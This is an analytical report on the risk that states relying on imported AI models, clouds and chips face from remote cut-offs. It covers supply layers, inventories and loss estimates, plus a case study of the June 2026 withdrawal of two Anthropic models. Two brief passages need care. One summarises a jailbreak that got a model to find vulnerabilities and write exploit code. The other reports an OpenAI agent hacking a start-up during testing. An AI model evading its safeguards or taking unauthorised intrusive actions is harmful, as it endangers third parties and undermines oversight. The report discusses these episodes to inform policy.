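# Remote disablement and dependency risk for states running imported AI models and chips

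## What an importing state depends on, and what can be shut off

Most states run artificial intelligence (AI) on technology that foreign companies supply. A tax office may answer enquiries with a language model that runs on a company's computers abroad, and a national research cluster in the capital may run on American chips. An importing state is one whose AI services depend on models, cloud services or chips that others control from abroad. The supplier state is the one whose law binds the company providing them, usually the United States and sometimes China. A cut-off is any loss of access caused by a decision of the supplier or the supplier state. It includes remote disablement, in which the supplier stops, from a distance, something already delivered or in use.

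Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that dependence on imported AI stopped being theoretical in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide for 18 days. Those models ran on the supplier's side of a network connection. Much of the other AI technology that a state imports does not, and it would fail differently.

### The layers of supply

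Analysts describe AI supply as a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes 14 layers containing 137 elements, but a coarser division into six is enough to identify where a cut-off could occur.

At the bottom are accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, which are usually data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) puts the American company Nvidia's share of the world market at around 80 per cent, but warns that estimates vary with the method of counting. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them using lithography machines, the most advanced of which come only from the Dutch company ASML. China has its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips and SMIC makes them, but it is small. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from Epoch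 AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The other large designers, including AMD, Google and Amazon, are American, like Nvidia. Installed accelerators need electricity and cooling from day to day. The importing state also needs foreign suppliers to replace units that fail and to provide more when demand grows.

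An importing state also depends mainly on the chip's maker for firmware and drivers. Firmware is low-level software stored on the device, and drivers let a server's operating system use the chip. The device normally accepts new firmware only if the maker has signed it cryptographically, so the state usually cannot replace it with firmware written by someone else. A cluster can run for a long time on the versions it has, but newer models and programming tools eventually require newer drivers, and security flaws remain unless they are patched.

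Data centres and cloud services hold the chips and rent them out. By Dale's figures, the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 32, 23 and 10 per cent of the world cloud market in 2024. A data centre on home soil can still depend on a foreign operator for its control plane, which handles accounts, permissions, configuration and updates and has to work all the time. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", which has a budget of $3.54 billion. A local government department owns it, but Oracle operates it, and it runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators.

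Ownership and territory also diverge in the wider supply chain. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but operations on Swiss soil to only one. For Vietnam, they link headquartered companies to one position and local operations to four. They add that neither a headquarters nor local operations are enough to establish that a government has control.

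A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights and enough accelerators can run the model. Most states with a national model project start from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and adapt it to local language and data. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose their base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. The next most common bases come from Mistral (French), Google (American) and Alibaba (Chinese). Once a state has downloaded the weights, it needs nothing more from the developer to run the model, so a cut-off would only deny it later versions. Training a model at home shifts the dependency from imported weights to imported chips. A consortium under SK Telecom trained the Korean model A.X K1 from scratch with government funding, using up to 1,536 Nvidia accelerators and about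 73 days of pretraining.

The developers of most of the strongest models keep the weights private and run the models on computers they own or rent. Customers use these hosted models over a network, so an importing state depends on a foreign supplier for every answer, and the supplier can stop providing them at any time.

Applications, the programs that officials and citizens use, are the top layer. Domestic firms write many of them, which can hide their dependence on foreign technology. If a local company builds a records assistant on a foreign-hosted model and has no substitute, the assistant fails if that model becomes unavailable.

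*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no state could supply all of this itself. In its ranking, the member states of the European Union lead in every layer except computing hardware, which the other layers depend on. It recommends "managed interdependence", meaning alliances and a spread of suppliers. Readers may want to discount that recommendation slightly because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all give money to the report's publisher, the Brookings Institution, which says that donations do not influence its findings. The conclusion about self-supply is hard to dispute because, as Dale points out, even the United States has no domestic maker of complete lithography systems.

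### How concentrated the supply is

According to CNAS, the United States and China together host 90 per cent of the computing power that companies use to build and run frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat the figure but say the two countries "control" this computing power, which is a stronger claim. The figure comes from an Epoch AI estimate that, in May 2025, about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China.

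That estimate is less reliable than its repeated use suggests. The dataset behind it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, and Epoch AI has since retired it, though the group believed that the overall distribution was broadly representative. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, advise treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Epoch AI published a newer estimate in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production. By this estimate, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else, compared with 10 per cent in the older figures. The two estimates measure different things, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. At the end of 2026, it is safer to put the combined American and Chinese share at about four-fifths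 than at nine-tenths.

Counting computing power by location also understates American reach, because American companies own data centres in other countries. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Governments own little by comparison, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that presents the retired dataset, reports that private companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. A government that wants to use this concentration against another state must therefore usually work through a company.

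### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that the shape of global economic networks produces lasting imbalances of power between states. Large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than other members have. A state with political authority over a hub can cut others off from what flows through the network (the chokepoint effect) or monitor the flow to gather information (the panopticon effect).

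A state needs more than a hub on its territory to gather information through it or to cut other states off from it. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with financial messaging, which banks use to notify each other of payments. In finance, the United States and its allies had the jurisdiction and domestic institutions to make companies both hand over information and exclude other states. With the internet, the United States could require companies to provide information, but it had no institutions for requiring them to shut another country out.

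Hosted models lend themselves to both effects. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. Most people would want a supplier to detect such misuse, but the same monitoring may also let it see what a foreign ministry types into the service, unless contracts or technical measures prevent this.

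An older school of thought expects such advantages to fade. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye held that dependence runs in both directions, that networks have several possible hubs, and that competitors fill the gaps over time. Farrell and Newman set out to answer them, and AI offers some support to each side. The five big American owners have increased their share of computing power, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that Chinese models, largely absent from national projects before 2025, now appear in those of six countries.

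The power to shut off a system also gives leverage when no one uses it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that comes from a position in the network. In May 2025 Malaysia announced that its national AI system would run on Huawei servers. According to Dale, it quickly retracted the plan under American pressure, although neither the buyer nor the seller was American and nobody had switched anything off.

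### Four kinds of cut-off

A supplier can refuse a service, withhold updates or licences, command a delivered device to stop, or refuse to supply replacements. These actions differ in how quickly they take effect and how easily anyone can undo them.

Refusing service is the quickest kind of cutoff to impose and among the easiest to reverse. In June 2026 customers lost access to the two Anthropic models without warning and regained it after 18 days, without any equipment changing hands.

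Withholding updates or licences does its damage later, and restoring them does not bring back a customer that has spent years moving to alternatives. When the US Department of Commerce restricted dealings with Huawei in May 2019, Google could no longer license its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Phones already sold kept working, but Huawei had to sell later models abroad without Google's app store, and it developed its own operating system.

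The clearest example of a command to a delivered device comes from farming. In 2022 Russian forces took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of them to Chechnya. The new holders could not start the machines because someone had locked them remotely. Such a lock takes effect as soon as the signal arrives and lasts until whoever controls it releases it or someone breaks it. It requires a machine with a locking mechanism and a connection, and a state would have to inspect a given accelerator to find out whether it has either.

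Cutting off replacement chips takes effect slowly. After the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had been selling to China, official Nvidia exports there paused, but the accelerators already in Chinese data centres kept working. Over the following year Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance, and by April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200. A government can lift such a ban in a day, but the buyer must then wait for new chips to be made, shipped and installed.

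### Ability, authority and motive

Arguments about "kill switches" often conflate three questions: whether the supplier is technically able to act, whether the law allows or compels it to, and whether anyone with that power has a reason to use it. A chip in a sealed room with no outside connection may be subject to American regulation and still be out of its maker's reach. The internet companies in Farrell and Newman's account hold a central position in the network, but there is no legal machinery for shutting a country out. Ability and authority can also lie with different parties. In June 2026 the government had the authority to cut off access and Anthropic had the technical ability, although a company that sells access has little commercial reason to withdraw it.

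The United States controls companies' exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces under a 2018 statute. A company may need an export licence from the bureau before it supplies a controlled item or technology to a particular country, customer or use. The bureau can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The rules also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which can include chips made in Taiwan. The bureau can tell a single company that a product now needs a licence without first publishing a general rule, as the government did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Violations can bring heavy fines and, if wilful, prison.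 The order goes to the supplier, so an importing state may first learn of it when the service stops.

An ally's law may block exports that American law does not cover. The Dutch government, under American pressure, does not allow ASML to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

Supplier states' stated reasons for restricting access deserve to be taken at face value. Since 2022 the United States has kept its best AI chips from China and certain other states that it regards as a security concern, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The June 2026 order was apparently a response to fears that the models could find and exploit software flaws well enough to make general availability dangerous. Neither concern implies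 hostility to an ally, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries still lost access. An importing state therefore cannot infer from friendly relations that it is safe.

Supplier states also have a reason for restraint, because customers who fear a cut-off look for alternatives. About 40 per cent of the national model projects that CNAS tracks now train models from scratch, the highest share so far. CNAS attributes the increase to worry about losing foreign providers, and it advises Washington to make access to American AI more predictable.

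## Listing the dependencies and measuring how long each service would last

A state's exposure depends much less on its suppliers' nationality than on survival time, meaning how long a service keeps working after a given cut-off begins. One foreign company may provide both a service that would stop within minutes of a cut-off and another that would run for years, so officials have to assess services one at a time.

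### Building the inventory

British financial regulators already require banks to identify their important services, set a limit on the disruption they can tolerate to each one, and show that they could stay within that limit. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) extends this method to AI, and most of the method also applies to a ministry.

The first step is to list the public services that use AI, such as answering tax enquiries or paying pensions. A list of AI contracts would miss many of these uses, though it would be quicker to compile. Shelby warns that AI often comes inside a purchased product, or enters when a team adds a model to its workflow without telling whoever keeps the register. Officials therefore have to ask each vendor which models its product calls, and ask again when the product changes.

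The second step is to trace each service down the layers, from the application through the model and the cloud to the firmware and the accelerators. At each layer the inventory needs four entries:

- **Supplier.** This is the company that could stop the component, which may not be the company that sends the invoice.
- **Governing law.** The law named in the contract is not enough. The entry should list every state whose law binds the supplier, including through export rules that reach goods made elsewhere.
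- **Last date on which the component ran without the supplier.** Someone has to have disconnected it and watched what happened. For many services the honest entry will be "never".
- **Survival time.** Each layer needs one figure for each kind of cut-off: refused service, withheld updates or licences, a command to stop, and refused replacements.

For any one kind of cut-off, a service lasts only until the first layer it depends on fails. If suppliers refused to provide replacement chips, an open-weight model on a ministry's own servers might keep running until the spare units ran out. How long it would run after a command to stop is unknown until someone inspects the hardware.

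For the third entry, officials often say that staff would take over if the AI failed, but Shelby counts this as a safeguard only if the staff are still there, still know how to do the work and practise it regularly. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces a rule-based system for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old system, which leaves it with no fallback even if its continuity plan lists one.

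Officials also need to decide what counts as "working". A service can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, perhaps because the supplier has changed the underlying model, and ordinary monitoring would miss this. Shelby proposes setting in advance the error rate at which the service counts as having failed, and measuring that rate with test questions whose answers are known. Shelby concedes that this is much harder with a hosted model, because the customer cannot see inside it.

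A large government will not be able to measure every service at once. Shelby sorts dependencies by importance and by whether the service could switch to another supplier, fall back on a reduced or manual process, or do neither. Important services that could do neither should be measured first.

### What the published schemes measure

Several organisations have published schemes for assessing dependence. They are useful for parts of this work, but none of them produces a survival time.

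The most detailed is the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which the Commission wrote for one of its own cloud tenders. The Commission uses it to assess each bidder against eight objectives, ranging from ownership and legal exposure to supply chain and environmental sustainability. For each objective, the bidder receives an assurance level from 0 (exclusive control from outside the EU) to 4 (complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies). The bidder also receives an overall score, which is a weighted average of the share of available points it earned on each objective. Supply chain has a weight of 20 per cent, strategic, operational and technological sovereignty 15 per cent each, law, data and security 10 per cent each, and the environment 5 per cent.

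An average of this kind can hide a fatal weakness. A provider with no points for operational sovereignty, which includes the ability to run the service without foreign help, could still score 85 per cent. To prevent this, the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* sets a provider's overall level at the lowest it receives on any objective, and uses the score only to rank bidders that have reached the required minimum. A state that used the score without the levels would lose that protection. It might also want different weights, since the Commission gave law and security low weights partly because its procurement procedure already covers them.

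The guidance comes closest to addressing survival time in its description of level 2, the minimum for the tender. If a level 2 service loses access to the underlying technology, it keeps running but no longer receives updates or security patches. The guidance gives no figure for how long a service can safely run that way. The Commission also acknowledges that level 4 is out of reach for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware, and that checking bidders' self-declarations takes a lot of work.

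The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June 2026 and not yet law, would establish a related set of levels. A provider at level 2 would have to list its software dependencies, block remote features that could disrupt the service, and have a migration plan in case a foreign state imposed restrictions. Any importing state could ask its suppliers for the same documents. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) notes that the proposal's definition of cloud services includes AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely, so it would cover hosted models. It would not cover hardware such as accelerators.

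The proposal would also require governments to assess the risks of their cloud use every two years, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Public bodies that found an undue risk would have twelve months to move to another provider. In *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures*, Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can yet estimate migration times robustly. A twelve-month move would also not help during a cut-off that lasts a few weeks.

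The Brookings framework of February 2026 assesses whole countries. For each layer of the AI stack, Tanner and colleagues ask whether a disruption there would hold up the other layers, whether the government could improve its position within about three to five years, whether real alternatives exist, and whether rules, diversification or technical design could reduce the exposure where foreign reliance is unavoidable. The answers are qualitative judgements that help a government choose where to invest, but they do not measure how long a particular service, such as a tax office's enquiry line, would last.

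CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) does not score dependence, but it is good evidence of how common foreign suppliers are. It finds at least one disclosed foreign partner in more than three-fifths of projects, and Nvidia chips in 45 per cent of infrastructure projects. Its practice of recording any company whose technology a project critically depends on, even without a formal partnership, is worth copying. But a state cannot use its entries in the index as an inventory of its dependencies, because the index leaves out government contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf access to commercial AI, which a cut-off of hosted models would hit first.

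### Putting a number on the loss

Once officials have survival times, they can estimate what a cut-off would cost. For a single service, the expected loss per year is

L = Σₖ pₖ × c × max(0, Dₖ − Tₖ)

Here k is one cut-off, such as "the model's supplier refuses service for 18 days", and Σₖ adds up the results for every cut-off on the list. The probability that cut-off k happens in a given year is pₖ, and c is the cost of one day without the service. Cut-off k lasts Dₖ days, and Tₖ is the service's survival time under that cut-off. The term max(0, Dₖ − Tₖ) is the number of days by which the cut-off outlasts the service, or zero if it doesn't. Adding up L for all services gives the total for the state.

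Ruohonen and colleagues offer a different formula, which multiplies five numbers between zero and one: the share of a system's components that sit in a given cloud, the strength of lock-in, the reach of foreign law, the probability of a disruption and its impact. The formula can rank clouds, but it doesn't include time, and its result is not in money, so nobody can compare it with the price of a backup. It also assigns zero risk to any system that runs entirely on its owner's premises, which understates the risk if the system uses imported accelerators.

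A hypothetical tax authority runs three AI services. A hosted model answers taxpayers' questions. An open-weight model on a foreign company's cloud sorts incoming letters. A copy of the same model on the authority's own servers checks tax returns for errors. The third arrangement is realistic. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports practical experiments in which AI-based public services ran effectively on premises with modest computing power and a modest budget.

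This example assumes a cut-off of 18 days, the length of the withdrawal of June 2026. All other inputs are invented. Each day a service is down costs €200,000, and each service has a 5 per cent chance per year of such a cut-off by the supplier it depends on. The hosted model stops at once. The cloud service lasts four days, assuming that machines already running carry on for a while after the operator freezes the account. The authority's own servers last 365 days without updates or spare parts.

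The fallback starts two days after a service stops and does 80 per cent of the service's work, so each day on the fallback counts as a fifth of a lost day. For the hosted model, this gives 2 + 0.2 × 16 = 5.2 lost days instead of 18.

| Service | Survival time (days) | Days lost, no fallback | Expected yearly loss | Days lost, with fallback | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0 | 18 | €180,000 | 5.2 | €52,000 |
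| Open-weight model, foreign cloud | 4 | 14 | €140,000 | 4.4 | €44,000 |
| Same model, own servers | 365 | 0 | €0 | 0 | €0 |
| Total | | 32 | €320,000 | 9.6 | €96,000 |

The probability affects the result most, because reasonable estimates of it vary most. At 1 per cent a year the total without a fallback is €64,000, and at 20 per cent it is €1.28 million. Halving or doubling the daily cost gives €160,000 or €640,000, and halving or doubling the length of the cut-off gives €140,000 or €680,000. The cloud service's survival time has less effect: raising it from zero to 18 days lowers the total from €360,000 to €180,000.

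The authority can make many decisions without knowing the precise probability of a cut-off. The fallback removes 70 per cent of the loss whatever the probability, provided that the probability is the same for both exposed services. If both services were cut off, the fallback would prevent 22.4 lost days, or €4.48 million in losses. A fallback that costs €300,000 a year therefore pays for itself if the yearly probability is above about 6.7 per cent. Officials only have to judge from past cases whether the probability is above or below that figure.

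The choice of which cut-offs to include can affect the expected loss even more than the inputs do. If the authority adds a year-long refusal of service with a 1 per cent probability, the expected loss without a fallback rises by €1.45 million, more than four times the figure for the 18-day cut-off. This is an overestimate, since the authority would presumably find a replacement within the year. Still, an inventory that considers only short interruptions will understate the risk to the more dependent services.

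Expected loss also does not show whether services would fail together. If a single government order could stop both the hosted model and the cloud, the expected loss would still be €320,000, but if the order came, the authority would face a €6.4 million bill and lose two services at once. Shelby recommends assessing each supplier across all the services that depend on it, because a supplier may be critical to the services as a group even if it is not critical to any one of them.

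### How inventories go wrong

A foreign operator can control a data centre on home soil, so the location of data does not show who controls it. Assuming that it does is probably the most common mistake. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) argues that a cloud service now extends well beyond the data centre, to login systems, monitoring, outside software, AI services and remote support. An inventory needs evidence of both legal and operational sovereignty, which *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes. Legal sovereignty is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, while operational sovereignty is the practical ability to see what the infrastructure is doing and act on it.

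Subcontractors are easy to miss because the buyer has no contract with them. In its own tender, the Commission examined the bidder and its whole chain of subcontractors and suppliers, and asked 19 of its 43 questions separately for each technical layer. Its proposed law is less thorough because, at the first two levels, the criteria for subcontractors cover only firms that deal directly with the cloud provider, so a subcontractor's own subcontractor could be missed.

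Shared login services can undo much of the independence a buyer has paid for. Suppose staff at the invented tax authority sign in to all three services through a foreign identity provider, and their sessions expire after a day. If that provider refused service for 18 days, the authority's own servers would keep running, but nobody could use them once the sessions expired. Their survival time would fall from 365 days to one, and at the same 5 per cent probability their expected loss would rise from nothing to €170,000 a year. The Commission's guidance includes identity and access management among the layers that a buyer should always treat as critical.

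Licence servers cause similar trouble after a delay. Some software contacts its maker at intervals to confirm that the customer's licence is still valid, and stops working if it gets no answer. The safe survival time to enter is the grace period the software allows after a failed check, which may be zero. Even if the software checks only every 30 days, a cut-off might begin the day before a check is due.

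Backups often depend on the same supplier as the service they protect. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, customers who reached Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else. A ministry that had arranged access to one model through two clouds had no backup against the order that cut off access. Backups can also share suppliers further down the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a second chip designer adds little if both designers rely on the same foundry, memory supplier or cloud platform. Officials should therefore trace each backup's dependencies through every layer, as they do for the service itself, and record the last date on which the backup ran on its own.

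## Checking hosted models: the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best-documented cut-off of hosted models so far. Officials can use it to see how much notice customers may get, what legal grounds a government may use, and how access is restored.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

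At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

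The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many requests also reach a model through an application programming interface (API), the connection that other software uses, and a single program may pass on questions from thousands of people whom the supplier cannot identify. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

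One customer recorded how quickly access ended. At 9:01 pm, Willison (2026) had already quoted Anthropic's announcement in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and still had access. A script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute got its first refusal at 9:59 pm (3:59 am on Saturday in Brussels), four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. An alert customer thus had about an hour's warning.

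The order barred an importing state's officials from using the models, so better nationality checks would not have helped that state. Without such checks, the cut-off also applied to Americans. This probably shortened it, because American businesses then had as much reason as foreign ones to want it lifted. A supplier that could sort its users by nationality could obey a similar order without disrupting its home market. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to companies, already advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. If they build them, the next cut-off could apply only to foreigners and last longer.

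### The dispute over the safeguards

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the report was hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint.

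*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the administration's, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and export controls were a reluctant last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust.

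Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, despite thousands of hours of attempts by the company, the US and British governments and private firms. Anthropic added that applying the same standard for recalls to every developer would halt new releases across the industry.

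Later tests supported the claim that the bypass was minor. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from them, but outsiders can repeat them on publicly available models. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

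The government's underlying worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for models like Fable 5. If a government waited for such a jailbreak before acting, attackers would already have it. Officials in an importing state can think the June order was disproportionate and still expect an American government to act on a more serious bypass.

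### How access came back

The two sides negotiated daily for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the exemption covered organisations listed in an annex to his letter and their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100, all of them American companies and federal agencies. A French engineer working for one of those companies could use the model again, but a French ministry could not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

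Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Lutnick tied the decision to promises by Anthropic, among them to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic published its own list of commitments:

- Designated government bodies get early access to models that push forward capabilities relevant to national security, and can test both the models and their safeguards before release.
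- The company notifies the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research and testing.
- It works with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

All of these run to the American government. None promises a foreign customer notice, continuity or compensation.

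Anthropic restored Fable 5 first on its own platform and apps, and said only that access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow as quickly as possible. A ministry that bought the model through a cloud provider may therefore have regained access later than Anthropic's direct customers. On the day the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5 for domestic and international partners, so an informal restriction may remain after a legal one ends.

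Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to screen requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. A government software team that had tested Fable 5 in the second week of June would have had to retest it in July.

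### Using export law against remote access

Until then, export controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. The outgoing Biden administration made the first attempt to control models themselves with the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. It required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, at first those trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule did not cover open-weight models, and it exempted companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, provided that the weights did not go to a country under an American arms embargo.

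The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule and planned to replace it, contrary to Rozenshtein's account that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A control on weights was therefore still on the books, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on other grounds in June 2026.

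He used an "is-informed" letter, a type of order addressed to a single company, which the government had already used to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. One is the power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

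Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that such an order might control, and they would affect a foreign customer very differently:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are a piece of technology that can cross a border. With a hosted model they never leave the supplier's servers, so the control would affect the supplier's foreign staff and hardly touch its customers.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Some of a model's answers might qualify. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that the supplier's filters could not hold back the dangerous ones.
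- **Any use of the model.** This would cut off every foreign user, whatever they asked.

Commerce's letter treats remote access through an API as a "release" of controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies widely relied on, BIS had held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export as long as they received no code or controlled technology. The House of Representatives evidently also thought BIS lacked power over remote access, since it passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to grant that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for applying the military-intelligence regulation, which concerns named countries, to every foreign person.

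These objections did not restore anyone's access. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers, but the case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and a supplier facing criminal penalties will generally obey a plausible order before contesting it. An importing state should therefore treat the supplier state's legal authority as sufficient whenever the supplier would comply, even if a court might later disagree.

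### What has followed

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between government and developers on releasing frontier models. The Anthropic dispute strengthened that cooperation. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after showing the government what the models could do. Semafor describes these partners as government-approved. OpenAI used milder wording, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company. It said that the government had asked for the limited release and that it had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks.

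If reviewers find a dangerous weakness in a model before release, foreign customers will wait for it, or never get it, but they will not have built a service on it. For a foreign government, that does much less harm than a withdrawal three days or three years after launch. Review before release also gives the supplier state a regular occasion to decide who receives a model first, and in June the first recipients were American.

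In July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the bill came after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology start-up during testing. The lawmakers were concerned about a model getting out of control, not about foreign customers, but a switch built for that purpose would also stop service to foreign customers.

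In November, BIS published a rule tightening one kind of remote access. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the rated performance of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 accelerators, and data centres that already provide more than that to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is American-owned.

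This rule covers the renting of computing power and does not require a licence for ordinary use of a hosted model. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. The rule also deleted the control on model weights. At the end of 2026, foreign users of hosted models face no standing licence requirement of the kind Lutnick imposed in June, but a developer could still receive another letter at any time.

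### Limits that suppliers set themselves

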